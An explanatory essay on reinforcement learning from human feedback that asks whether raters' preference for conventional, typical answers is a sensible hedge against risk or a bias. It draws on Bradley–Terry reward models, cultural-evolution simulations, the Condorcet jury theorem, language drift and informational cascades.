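# Are conventional answers safer choices? Tested quality and lower risk as reasons for raters' preference for typical text

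## How ratings train a model, and the argument for preferring the expected

Companies that build AI assistants train them partly on human judgments. They start from a base model, which is a language model trained only to predict text. People compare answers that the model writes, and further training makes the kind of answer they chose more likely. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

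Raters comparing two answers tend to favour the more typical one, such as a phrase they have met before or a joke built like other jokes. This may be sensible when they can't tell in advance which odd phrases will fail, though researchers usually call it a bias. Many writers and readers have already tested a familiar phrase, while an odd one sometimes goes badly wrong. Whether this defence works depends partly on how training uses the ratings.

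### Two condolence notes

A model asked to "Write one line for a card to a colleague whose father has died" might produce two answers, "So sorry for your loss" and "So sorry for your Sundays". If the colleague spent every Sunday with his father, the second line may be the one he remembers. Otherwise it is baffling and may look like a typing error. A rater who knows nothing about the family picks the first. The two answers and the rater's choice make one preference pair.

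Collection methods differ in how much detail raters can give about their preferences. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties. Even when raters can mark a preference as strong or weak, engineers often discard the strength and train only on which answer the rater chose. Lambert also points out that the chosen answer only has to beat the alternative and may not be good itself. Both condolence notes could be poor, for example.

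To turn choices into scores, engineers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for contests between two items. Give note A the score a and note B the score b. Then

P(A beats B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Suppose 100 raters see the two notes and 73 choose "loss". The formula fits that result with a score gap of about 1. A gap of 2 would predict 88 choices out of 100, and a gap of zero would predict an even split. Only the gap matters, so scores of 5 and 4 predict the same choices as 1 and 0. In his lecture *IFT, Reward Models, & Rejection Sampling*, Lambert calls the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature".

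The approximation leaves out how widely raters' opinions of an answer vary. If 73 of 100 raters choose "loss" over the Sundays line, all 100 may find "loss" slightly better but waver, or 27 may love the Sundays line while 73 think it is awful. Both cases give the same gap between the scores, because the scores reflect only how often each answer wins.

Nobody can collect ratings for every answer a model might write, so engineers use preference pairs to train a reward model, which predicts how highly raters would score an answer. It is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. For each pair, the training procedure computes a loss, ln(1 + e^(rejected score − chosen score)), and adjusts the reward model to make it smaller. If the reward model gives the chosen "loss" note 0.2 and the rejected "Sundays" note 0.5, the training loss is 0.85. Once the "loss" note scores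 1 point higher than the "Sundays" note, the training loss falls to 0.31. After many thousands of such pairs, the reward model can score notes that no rater has seen.

People often disagree about which text is best, as an early and well-documented case shows. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked hired labelers to pick the best of four texts rather than the better of two. The researchers agreed with one another about 60 percent of the time, where guessing would give 25 percent. They agreed with the labelers on 38 percent of the sentiment comparisons and 46 percent of the comparisons between summaries of online posts. A reward model trained on such data fits an average of these conflicting judgments.

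### The pull toward the base model

A training algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher on the reward model. Without a check, training also pushes the language model toward text that scores well only because of the reward model's errors. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason for penalizing drift from a fixed reference model. An answer loses points according to how much more probable it has become than it was under that model. If training has made an answer ten times as probable, the deduction is 2.3 times a constant that the engineers choose. The reference is often a version of the base model that has already had some training on example answers, so "close to the base model" is a slight simplification.

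Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to protect against errors and, in their style experiments, to keep the text coherent and on topic while people judged only style. The penalty therefore discourages strange text even if raters have no preference for typical text. If raters also mark strange text down out of caution, both the penalty and the ratings steer the finished model away from it.

Lambert reports in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* that some 2026 recipes for models that work through long tasks with tools, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, leave out the penalty.

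### Typicality and surprise

Studies of raters' taste usually measure how ordinary a text is by its typicality, which is the average logarithm of the probability a base model assigns to each token (a word or a piece of one). Surprise is the same number with the sign reversed, so unusual text has high surprise. With natural logarithms, both are measured in nats.

Here is the calculation for the two notes. The probabilities are invented, but they have a plausible shape.

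| Word | Probability given the prompt and the words before it | Surprise (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| So | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| sorry | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| for | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| your | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| loss | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Sundays (in place of "loss") | 0.0001 | 9.21 |

"So sorry for your loss" averages 0.80 nats per word, and "So sorry for your Sundays" averages 2.62. For comparison, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, found averages of 1.9 and 2.1 nats per token in very short stories written by two small base models.

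The opening tokens of any text are hard to predict when the reader model is given no context, and they raise the average score more in a short text. One model had answered a story prompt with the single word "Silence", which scored 6.2 nats without the prompt. To correct this, Nik Khah and Bahreini placed the writing prompt before the story and averaged over the story's tokens only.

Even with such a fix, the average measures wording far better than it measures ideas. Replacing one word with a strange one triples the average surprise of a five-word note, but adds only about 0.05 nats in a 200-word answer, which would be lost among ordinary differences of style. An eccentric idea therefore counts as typical when the prose is conventional, and a sound idea counts as atypical when the prose is eccentric.

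### Common, expected, easy to read, good

Discussions of raters' taste slide between four properties of a text that often go together and can come apart.

A word is common if people use it a lot, and expected if it is probable in its context. "Condolences" is a fairly rare word, but it is one of the few likely to follow "please accept my". Reading researchers distinguish the two properties, with some difficulty. In *Word Frequency and Predictability Dissociate in Naturalistic Reading*, Shain (2024) used a large collection of reading-time data to test whether they have separate effects. A review of the field, *Prediction in reading*, reports that he found predictability, computed with the language model GPT-2, helped explain reading times in six collections of natural text independently of word frequency. According to the same review, the relation between the two effects is far from clear.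 Typicality as defined above measures how expected a phrase is, and gives little direct information about how many people use it.

*Fluency, prediction and motivation* defines processing fluency as the felt ease or effort of a mental process such as perceiving or deciding. Expected words make reading feel easier, since readers slow down at unpredictable ones, but so do things unrelated to expectation, such as clear print. People tend to like what they process easily. *Everything's Relative?* sets out a theory that ease signals safety and the absence of threat, and that people take the pleasant feeling for a reaction to the thing itself. In this theory, a sense of safety influences what people like without their weighing any risk.

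Many researchers have assumed that more probable text is better text. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024) explain the reasoning in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*. A language model trained on human writing gives high probability to human-like text, and people should judge human-like text to be better. This assumption holds up to a point. For *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) collected human ratings of stories and summaries, some written by people and some generated by models that chose their words in different ways. The best-rated stories were about as predictable as the average text drawn at random from the model, while the worst-rated were mostly too predictable. They also note that in machine translation, the single most probable output is often an empty string.

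The result shows that more probable text isn't always better. It doesn't show that raters today penalise predictable text, because those models were small by present standards, and choosing the likeliest words made them dull and generic in a way that assistants now mostly avoid. Nik Khah and Bahreini, summarising earlier work, report that models also often produce defective text when engineers push them toward improbable words.

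It also matters which texts one compares. Tan and colleagues prove that in large batches of text drawn from a model after RLHF, a higher average reward goes with a lower average probability under the model before RLHF. The training combines the two quantities, so an answer becomes likely either because it was likely already or because it scores well. Among likely answers, those that were less likely before training therefore have higher rewards. Someone who looked only at a finished assistant's output could conclude that raters dislike typical text, even if they actually like it.

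### The argument

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, found that raters favour typical text even between answers rated equally correct. Their typicality weight, α, measures how much a rating rises with typicality when measured quality stays fixed. They argue that this preference causes much of mode collapse, in which a trained model concentrates on a few answers where many would do. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can also leave a model too varied.

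The case for the raters runs as follows. No single work seems to make all of it; its parts come from separate literatures.

1. What is common has been selected for quality.
2. Unusual answers vary more in quality than typical ones, and more of them are very bad.
3. A rater who cannot fully check an answer does well to avoid that spread.
4. So the preference for typical answers is rational and not a bias.

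A phrase's popularity is evidence of its quality only if the people who used it could see how others received it and dropped phrases that failed. Their choices must also have been at least partly independent. If a million people copied "sorry for your loss" from the same rack of cards, that is much weaker evidence than if they had each tried several phrases and kept that one. They must also have selected for the quality the rater wants. A condolence phrase may have lasted because it never offends, which is a real merit but a narrower one than comfort. The rating studies measure how probable text is under a base model, so the argument also has to connect probable wording to wording that many people have tested.

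The claim about unusual answers concerns their quality spread, how far quality varies around its average, and their downside tail, the share that are very bad. This differs from the simpler claim that unusual answers are worse on average. Suppose each note is scored from 0 to 10 by how the bereaved colleague takes it. The conventional note gets 6 every time, while the unusual one gets 9 half the time and 3 the other half. The averages are equal, so only someone with risk aversion, who would accept lower expected quality in return for less uncertainty, has a reason to prefer the conventional note. If the unusual note instead gets 9 only a quarter of the time and 3 otherwise, its average drops to 4.5. Everybody should then choose the conventional note, and risk aversion isn't needed to explain the choice. The defence therefore depends on unusual answers having a wide quality spread and a large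 downside tail, and this must be true of the model samples that raters actually see, rather than of unusual writing by people.

Choosing typical text to avoid the risk of a bad answer makes sense only if the rater still can't tell how good the answer is after reading it. Someone comparing two jokes can mostly judge them by whether she laughed. Someone comparing two paragraphs about drug interactions can check very little by reading them, so familiar wording might be a reasonable clue. Ziegler and colleagues saw something similar when their summarising models learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Labelers preferred these summaries even to ones written by people, and the researchers suspected that some labelers were using copying as a quick test of accuracy. But this kind of caution also makes sense only if a bad answer would hurt the rater, or someone she is choosing for, more than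 a good one would help. A rater paid by the comparison isn't choosing an answer for anyone to use.

The conclusion could be false even if the premises are true. Raters might like typical text because it reads easily, and this habit might be useful because it happens to steer them away from bad answers, even if they aren't trying to reduce risk. Better evidence that they are managing risk would be a preference that grows where checking is hard and errors have serious consequences, and shrinks where neither is true. The argument also assumes that raters have a settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters construct many of their ratings on the spot. When they removed the least consistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether a text was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts.

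"Bias" also has two meanings here. A rater is biased in one sense if her choices work against her own aims, and a rater whose choices reflect a sensible attitude to risk is not biased in this sense. In the other sense, a measurement is biased if it differs systematically from what its user takes it to measure. If engineers want to know which condolence note is better, but the ratings mix "better" with "safer", their measurement is biased even if the raters were sensible.

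## When survival among many users is evidence of quality

The idea that long use is a sign of merit comes from arguments about law and custom. In 1790 Edmund Burke, attacking the French Revolution, wrote that each person's "private stock of reason" was probably small and that people would do better to draw on "the general bank and capital of nations, and of ages". *Prudential Statecraft and the True Social Contract* quotes more of the passage, in which Burke says that he and his countrymen cherish their prejudices (he means inherited opinions) more the longer they have lasted and the more widely they have prevailed. He treats age and spread as signs of the same thing, but a new phrase can spread widely with almost no testing, as when a million people forward a sentence within a week.

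In an essay on the Foundation for Economic Education's website, the economist Friedrich Hayek argues that a society can draw on more knowledge than any of its members has when many people adjust their efforts to one another. Vermeule (2007), in *Common-Law Constitutionalism and the Limits of Reason*, attributes to Hayek a similar claim about judge-made law, that the rules contain more information than any judge or litigant who helped make them.

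If this is right, someone can benefit from a custom without knowing the reason for it. In 1929, G. K. Chesterton illustrated the practical lesson with a reformer who wants to clear away a fence across a road because he sees no use for it. Chesterton replies that he may not do so until he can say why somebody put it there. Similarly, an editor might cut "at the wall" from "switch off at the wall before opening the case" because the words look redundant, without knowing that parts of some devices stay live when only their own switch is off.

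Hayek's argument supports convention less than this suggests. In the same essay, he calls for giving unknown individuals the greatest possible opportunity to learn new facts and act on them. Knowledge can accumulate in a custom only while some people are free to try something else and others can see the results.

### When copying the majority pays

Researchers who study cultural evolution have modelled this. Henrich and Boyd (1998), in *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences*, simulated groups of people choosing between two behaviours. Each group's environment is in one of two states, each favouring a different behaviour. In every generation, people copy someone older, then look for evidence of their own. They act on that evidence if it is clear enough and otherwise keep the behaviour they copied. A few people move between groups, and people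 with the wrong behaviour for their environment are more likely to die.

Two inherited traits evolve in the simulation. One is how much a person relies on copying, and the other is conformity, or how strongly a copier favours the majority. If 73 percent of the older generation behave in one way, a copier with no conformity has a 73 percent chance of picking up that behaviour, and a conformist has a higher chance.

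Conformity evolved under a very wide range of conditions, but people relied heavily on copying only when the environment was stable. They copied about 67 percent of the time when the environment had a 98 percent chance of staying the same from one generation to the next, and only 20 percent of the time when that chance fell to 70 percent. Those who still copied nearly always favoured the majority, and conformity declined only when the environment changed in about four generations out of ten. Copying the majority is therefore a good way to copy, but the rate of environmental change determines whether copying is worthwhile at all.

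John Tooby had objected to an earlier model by Boyd and Richerson, in which the environment varied from place to place but not over time. He argued that newly useful behaviour is rare just after a sudden change, so strong conformity would stop it from spreading. The 1998 simulations included such changes and conformity still evolved, presumably because people who learned for themselves kept reintroducing the useful behaviour until it was common enough to copy. Conformity weakened when individual learning was close to guesswork, and the majority was therefore hardly a better guide than one person picked at random.

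A rater who judges an answer on its content when she can, and falls back on the familiar when she can't, follows much the same rule as the people in the simulation. But bad behaviours disappear in the simulation because a wrong choice can kill. A bad phrase does its user far less harm, so it may last much longer.

### A filter for phrases

A calculation with invented numbers shows how strongly survival can indicate that a phrase is good. Suppose there are 1,000 new phrasings, of which 200 are good and 800 are bad. In each round of use, people try every remaining phrasing. They keep a good one with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.5, so their judgment is only a little better than chance.

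| Independent rounds of use | Good phrasings left | Bad phrasings left | Chance that a survivor is good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| 1 | 160 | 400 | 29% |
| 2 | 128 | 200 | 39% |
| 3 | 102 | 100 | 51% |
| 5 | 66 | 25 | 72% |
| 10 | 21 | 1 | 96% |

In terms of odds, each round multiplies the odds that a surviving phrase is good by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6:

odds after n rounds = 0.25 × 1.6ⁿ

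After five rounds, the odds have risen from 0.25 to about 2.6, or a 72 percent chance. Mediocre judges can therefore produce a fairly reliable stock of phrases if there are enough rounds.

If only the first user judges and all the later ones repeat her choice, the odds that a surviving phrase is good stay at 0.4, a 29 percent chance, however many people copy her. Partial copying gives a result between this and fully independent judgment. If each of the four later users has an even chance of judging for herself and otherwise copies, the chance that a surviving phrase is good is 45 percent.

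The filter also removes most of the good phrasings, about 134 of the 200 after five rounds. About 15 percent of all the dropped phrasings were good, not far below the 20 percent among phrasings nobody has tried. An unusual phrase may have been dropped or may never have been tried, but in this example that makes little difference to its chance of being good. The familiar phrase is more likely to be good almost entirely because it has survived the five rounds.

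The better a rater is at judging phrases, the more she should trust her own reaction over that record. Suppose she is no better a judge than one of the earlier users. A familiar phrase that she dislikes still has a 51 percent chance of being good, while a new phrase that she likes has only a 29 percent chance, so she should choose the familiar one. If she is a much better judge, who likes 90 percent of good phrases and 10 percent of bad ones, the chances become 23 percent for the familiar phrase and 69 percent for the new one, so she should choose the new one.

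### What can stop the filter from working

If users keep good and bad phrases at the same rate, a phrase's survival doesn't change the odds that it is good. Something has to make bad phrases less likely to last. Vermeule finds the same gap in theories that judge-made law evolves toward good rules. Selection requires variation, a way of passing things on, and an advantage for the better variants. Law and language clearly have the first two. For law, economists have proposed that wasteful rules lose people money, so the losers pay more to attack these rules than the winners pay to defend them. Vermeule replies that small changes in the assumptions reverse the result. For example, a court may respond to a challenge by confirming the bad rule, which makes it harder to remove.

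The equivalent for phrases is someone seeing that their wording was misunderstood and changing it. This happens all the time in conversation, but far less with a printed leaflet, whose writer never meets the people who misread it.

Users may also judge well but for a purpose that the rater doesn't share. Companies have carefully decided many times to keep "We apologise for any inconvenience", and they have reason to like it because it lets them apologise without admitting anything. That doesn't help a rater who wants an apology that sounds sincere. In Vermeule's account, well-organised litigants who often return to court can likewise push the law toward rules that suit them.

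Purposes and circumstances also change. Vermeule points out that a process can move steadily toward good rules and still be far from them at any given moment if the world changes faster than the rules do. "Dear Sirs" was once the normal way to open a letter to a British law firm, and many readers now find it rude to the women who work there. Following Pascal and Bentham, Vermeule also argues that earlier generations had less experience to go on than later ones, because they could not see how things turned out.

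The rounds of use must be independent, but Vermeule explains that discussion among users is harmless as long as they don't simply adopt whatever someone else chose. Real groups often don't meet this condition. Davis-Stober (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, notes that when people can see each other's predictions, the predictions become more alike and the group can become less accurate. Phrases also spread without being tested, whether by chance, because shared wording is convenient, or because popular things attract attention, and language models now add untested copies of their own.

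### Common answers and the jury theorem

A common answer to a question of fact is a different case. It is common because many people think it is true, whether or not they have tested it. The standard argument for trusting it is the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem. The theorem applies when a question has one right and one wrong answer and each person independently has a better than even chance of choosing the right one. The chance that the majority is right then approaches certainty as the group grows. If each person is right 60 percent of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right 75 percent of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 about 98 percent.

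When individuals are right only 40 percent of the time, a larger group is more likely to choose the wrong answer. The majority in a group of 11 is right 25 percent of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 is right about 2 percent of the time.

Such questions are easy to find. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, probably because they knew it was a large, historic city in that state. The capital is Harrisburg, and the minority who said no probably knew this. Most people also said yes, correctly, when asked whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina.

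Asking people how sure they are doesn't separate the two cases, because yes-voters and no-voters were about equally confident on both questions. Prelec and colleagues also prove that the problem is general. They construct two questions with opposite right answers on which ideally rational people would split in the same proportions, with the same levels of confidence, so no rule based only on votes and confidence can get both right.

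Their solution is to ask each person to predict how others will vote, and then to pick the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted. Suppose 90 percent of people would say "yes" if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60 percent would say "yes" if it weren't, so "yes" wins either way. People know these two figures but not which situation they are in, so their predictions of the "yes" vote fall between the two, averaging perhaps 80 percent. Philadelphia isn't the capital, so the actual "yes" vote is 60 percent. "No" gets 40 percent when people predicted 20, so the method picks "no", which is correct.

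Across 490 questions about capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, this method made 21 percent fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48 percent on state capitals but only 14 percent on general knowledge. The method can't supply knowledge that nobody in the group has, and it will pick the wrong answer if the available evidence is misleading.

A base model's probability for an answer is roughly like a share of the vote, because it depends on how often people write that answer in similar contexts. It doesn't include the share people expected the answer to get, so high typicality alone can't distinguish a popular wrong answer, like Philadelphia, from a popular correct one, like Columbia.

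Guesses about art prices are the closest parallel to raters who play safe. Prelec and colleagues showed professionals and laypeople 90 twentieth-century artworks and asked them to guess each work's price range. Expensive works are rare, so it is sensible to guess low on a piece you don't recognise. But every voter knows this, and a vote counts that one fact once per voter. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30 percent chance of placing it above $30,000, while the majority of the professional panel did so only 10 percent of the time. Raters who each reasonably assume that odd answers are seldom excellent could outvote an excellent odd answer in the same way.

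Shared errors weaken crowds even where the average person is fairly competent. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, studied professional economic forecasters in a survey run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. The crowd's forecast beat most of the individual forecasters less than 70 percent of the time. In simulated crowds of unbiased forecasters, it did so practically every time. Vermeule gives an example in which offsetting errors strengthen a group. Three people who are each right 80 percent of the time aren't guaranteed a correct majority. Adding two people who are each right only 30 percent of the time can guarantee one, if those two tend to be right when the others are wrong. On average three of the five are right, and with a suitable pattern of errors three are right every time.

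How strongly a common answer's survival suggests quality also depends on the alternative. Burke compared tradition with one person's reasoning, but Vermeule's main objection is that judges usually choose between what many past judges thought and what many legislators think now. Similarly, an unusual answer from a language model may be a one-off, or it may be the standard answer of a smaller group. Pharmacists, for example, may warn about a drug in words that most people never use, but that they have tested much more thoroughly than the public has tested its own. Prelec and colleagues describe ordinary voting as biased toward shallow information that everybody shares, at the expense of such specialised knowledge.

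### If everyone defers to tradition

If everyone takes Burke's advice, tradition becomes a less reliable guide. People who follow a tradition because they think it is well informed add no information to it, so the more of them there are, the weaker their agreement is as evidence. Vermeule calls this the Burkean paradox and compares it to pollution, since each person benefits from relying on tradition but together they reduce its value. Vermeule (2009), in *Many-Minds Arguments in Legal Theory*, lists free-riding on other people's thinking among the reasons larger groups can judge worse than smaller ones.

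The process can start with rational people. Suppose the first three people to face a choice happen to make the same mistake. The fourth has some evidence of her own, but three people's evidence seems to outweigh it, so she copies them. Everyone after her does the same, so a thousand people may end up agreeing based on the evidence of only three.

The objection applies to preference pairs. If a rater picks the more typical answer because it is more typical, the engineers learn only what they could have computed from the base model. Vermeule cites a remedy from Cass Sunstein's work on dissent: someone who wants to help the group, and not just to be right herself, should ignore what earlier people said and report her own view. Engineers presumably pay raters to report their own views too.

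The best reply on behalf of tradition distinguishes adopting a practice from keeping it. Someone who copies a cake recipe without a thought will still notice if the cake sinks. She added no information when she chose the recipe, but she adds some when she decides whether to bake it again, and the filter calculation depends only on that second decision. Vermeule concedes that deference reduces the number of judgments that count, though not to zero, and that people who follow a well-informed leader may do better than they would alone. In Henrich and Boyd's simulations, about a third of learning was still individual rather than copied when the environment stayed the same 98 percent of the time.

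The reply holds only to the extent that users see results and can act on them. Vermeule thinks mistaken precedents are hard to dislodge because courts wait for cases to come to them. The US Supreme Court seldom takes up a question on which all the lower courts agree, and litigants who know this don't bother to raise it. Readers are often just as passive, and few write back to complain about a dull letter. A rater is in an even weaker position, because she compares two answers and uses neither. Even if the reply justifies the tradition she relies on, it doesn't make her vote informative.

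### A warning, a condolence and a metaphor

The warning "Never open the radiator cap while the engine is hot" passes these tests well. Henrich and Boyd use it as an example of something people learn quickly and painfully. Drivers who ignore it discover the danger at once and independently of each other, and hot coolant is as dangerous now as it was fifty years ago. A rater who knows nothing about cars therefore has good reason to prefer an answer that includes the usual warning.

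Henrich and Boyd give advice to avoid long exposure to the sun as a case where personal experience teaches almost nothing, because skin cancer may appear 20 or 30 years later. Medical research supports the advice, and the number of people who repeat it adds little evidence. People who obey a warning also never find out whether they had to, so a needless warning can last as long as a vital one. A warning's survival is therefore better evidence that following it does no harm than that ignoring it would be harmful.

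A condolence formula may have lasted only because it never offends. Users can't easily select for comfort, because bereaved people tend to thank everyone. Suppose 20 percent of phrases are inoffensive, 20 percent are comforting, and the two qualities are unrelated. If users select only against offence, five rounds of the filter raise the chance that a phrase is inoffensive to 72 percent but leave the chance that it comforts at 20 percent. That may be enough for a card to a distant colleague, and the rater is right to choose the formula. If she is writing to a close friend, she wants to know whether the phrase will comfort, and the formula's long record is hardly evidence of that.

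A stock metaphor such as "the tip of the iceberg" changes as people use it. Early readers may have pictured the ice under the water, but most readers today probably don't. If each round of use in the filter makes a fifth of the surviving good metaphors stale, so that they join the bad ones, the chance that a survivor is good after five rounds is 34 percent, compared with 72 percent without the wear. This assumes that a good metaphor makes the reader see something. If it only has to help the reader understand quickly, use does no damage and probably helps. A rater comparing two explanations of a tax rule can therefore safely prefer the one with the iceberg, but if she is comparing two poems, the metaphor's long use should count against it.

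## How phrases and answers become common without being better

People keep using phrases for many reasons besides finding that they work. They may need to match what others write, or they may repeat what they happened to hear or what is easiest to say. If reasons like these explain most common phrases, then people mostly have not selected those phrases for quality, and the raters' defence needs other support.

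### Habits that work because people share them

British letter writers traditionally end with "Yours faithfully" after "Dear Sir" and with "Yours sincerely" after a name. The reverse rule would have worked just as well. The philosopher David Lewis analysed such habits in his 1969 book *Convention*, and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes his account as arguably still the received view in philosophy.

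Lewis starts from situations in which people do best by coordinating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of two people who want to have dinner together at either Luigi's or Fabio's and don't care which. Once they are in the habit of going to Luigi's, each has a reason to go there because the other will.

In Lewis's definition, a habit is a convention if everyone follows it, expects everyone else to follow it, and wants everyone to follow it as long as nearly everyone does. People must also have roughly the same preferences about the possible outcomes, and there must be an alternative that they would have wanted everyone to follow if nearly everyone had followed that instead. All of this must be common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on.

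The alternative can be better than the convention. Suppose Fabio's improves its food, so that meeting there is worth 2 to each person, while meeting at Luigi's is still worth 1. Anyone who goes to Fabio's alone gets 0. If both people are used to Luigi's, neither gains by switching alone, so they may keep eating the worse food for years. A convention can therefore last even if nobody chose it for its quality.

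A rater can still be right to reward a convention that became common without being better. Americans read "03/04/2026" as March 4 and British readers read it as 3 April, so an answer for an American reader should put the month first. If Americans had settled on the British order, putting the month first would be the wrong choice. The rater knows in advance that the other order will mislead the reader, so she doesn't need a long record of successful use to justify her choice, and she isn't avoiding an uncertain risk.

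A phrase can be valuable because people share it or because it has accumulated quality. One way to separate the two is to ask whether the phrase would work on someone who had never heard it. "Never open the radiator cap while the engine is hot" would, but "Yours faithfully" would puzzle them. "Sorry for your loss" has both kinds of value, because its words make sense on their own and a bereaved colleague also recognises that the sender has done the customary thing. Such mixtures may be common. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cailin O'Connor treats arbitrariness as a matter of degree and expects almost everything to be at least a little conventional.

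Lewis also thought that conventions tend to become norms, so that people distrust or reproach those who break them. This gives a cautious rater another reason to prefer the customary form. For example, a letter to a judge that opens with "Hey" may harm its writer even though its meaning is clear.

These reasons apply only where readers benefit from a writer doing what others do. The philosopher Wayne Davis argues against Lewis that fashions don't solve coordination problems, since we don't usually care how other people dress. Similarly, a joke doesn't get funnier because everyone else is telling it. Coordination gives raters a good reason to prefer the expected date format, unit or meaning of a word, but little reason to prefer the expected joke or idea.

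### Copying by chance

Imagine an office of ten people where half end their emails with "Best", half end them with "Regards", and nobody prefers either. Each month, everyone copies the sign-off that a randomly chosen colleague used the month before. One sign-off becomes a little more common by luck, which makes it more likely to be copied, and after a little over a year on average the whole office is using it. A new employee might think her colleagues had found something wrong with the other one, when it disappeared by chance.

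Biologists call this process drift when it happens to genes. It is slower in large groups, and would take about 115 years in an office of 1,000 people. At any point, a sign-off's chance of eventually taking over equals its current share, so a sign-off just invented by one employee in an office of ten has a 10 percent chance.

Guerrero Montero, Karjus and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Detection and Quantification of Selective Forces in Language Change*, use a formula that covers both chance and preference. If a share x of people now use a form, the odds that the next person picks it are

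odds = eˢ × x / (1 − x)

where s is the strength of selection. When s is zero, people copy at random. When s is 0.47, the odds grow by a factor of 1.6 per round, the same factor as in the filter calculation. But s combines every reason for favouring a form, including reasons that have nothing to do with quality.

Bentley, Hahn and Shennan (2004) argued in *Random drift and culture change* that people often choose without regard to value. In their model, people usually copy someone at random and occasionally invent something new. Most inventions vanish, while a few become enormously popular without being any better. The simulated pattern closely matched the popularity of American first names and of pottery motifs from German farming settlements of about 5000 BC. Bentley and colleagues also predicted, from the number of different names in the census, that the slopes of the popularity curves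 for girls' and boys' names would differ by 0.13. The measured difference was 0.14.

A match like this is weak evidence for drift, because other processes can produce similar curves. Studies that look more closely at names mostly reject pure drift. *Measuring frequency-dependent selection in culture* (2021) easily rejects it for names in the United States. For South Australia, *Inferring processes of cultural transmission* (2017) finds that random copying predicts too few very popular names, and that a bias against new names might explain the difference. Parents with that bias behave much like the raters, making common names more common without making them better. In Norway, according to *You Name It*, surnames behave much as drift predicts and first names much less so, which makes sense because people mostly inherit surnames but choose first names.

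Grammar allows a better test, since old texts record how competing forms rose and fell. Newberry, Ahern and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting evolutionary forces in language change*, studied 36 English verbs that have two past tenses, such as "sneaked" and "snuck". They counted about 700,000 uses in American texts from 1810 to 2009 and tested whether random copying could explain the changes. They rejected that explanation for six of the 36 verbs, but estimated that 30 percent of these rejections were false alarms, so perhaps four of the six are real.

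Newberry and colleagues also found selection in some larger changes of grammar. Chance is a poor explanation for the change from "You say not" to "You do not say", but it could explain the change from "Say they?" to "Do they say?". They suggest that "do" first spread in questions by chance, and that speakers then favoured it elsewhere for consistency or because it was easier.

Failing to reject chance doesn't prove that chance was responsible, because the test can miss weak selection. The results also depend on the method. *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora* (2018) criticised the test because its results can change with the length of the periods used to group the texts. Guerrero Montero and colleagues re-examined the same verbs with a method they consider more reliable and identified ten that were probably under selection. They too found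 it difficult to rule out chance for most of the 36 verbs. Only three of the ten, "light", "wake" and "smell", are also on the earlier study's list.

We can't learn much from this about phrases that fail badly. Newberry and colleagues included only verbs whose two past-tense forms each appeared at least 50 times, so any form that listeners couldn't understand had probably disappeared long before. Their results are a reason to doubt that the most common of several accepted phrasings is the best. But accepted phrasings could still be much better than those nobody uses, and a rater may well be choosing between an accepted phrasing and a one-off.

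Chance also matters more for rare words, because fewer people use them and each copying accident has a larger effect. Other things being equal, a rater should therefore trust conventional wording less when it expresses something people rarely say.

Even where people did select a form, they may have favoured it because of a rhyme or an official decision, whether or not it communicated better. "Dove" gained on "dived" as "drove" became more common with the arrival of cars, and Newberry and colleagues think speakers were following the rhyme. "Quit" likewise gained on "quitted" as people used "hit" and "split" more. Guerrero Montero and colleagues could tell from Spanish texts roughly when spelling reforms took place, because writers switched to the new spellings.

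A phrase can also lose the quality people choose it for because they choose it so often. In medieval English, "Ic ne secge" gave way to "I ne seye not" and then to "I say not". One long-standing explanation is that speakers overuse the more emphatic negative until it becomes normal and loses its emphasis.

### Popularity that feeds on itself

Even sensible people can make a bad phrase popular by copying the mistakes of the first few users. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, calculated how often such copying leads to the wrong choice.

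In their simplest model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private hint that is right with probability p, where p is more than a half. She also sees what everyone before her chose, but not their hints or how their choices turned out.

The first person follows her hint. The second makes the same choice if her own hint agrees, and tosses a coin if it doesn't. If the first two made the same choice, the third does best to copy them, whatever her own hint. Her choice therefore adds no information, so everyone after her copies too, which is called an informational cascade. If the first two made different choices, their choices cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first.

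The chance that people end up in the right cascade is

p(1 + p) / (2(1 − p + p²))

| Chance that one hint is right | Chance that a cascade is right | Chance that the majority of 101 independent people is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 63% | 98% |
| 70% | 75% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 86% | over 99.9% |

If each hint is right 60 percent of the time, a million people who agree because of a cascade are only slightly more reliable than one person deciding alone. Cascades also start quickly. Even when hints are barely better than a coin toss, the chance that one starts within the first ten people is above 99.9 percent.

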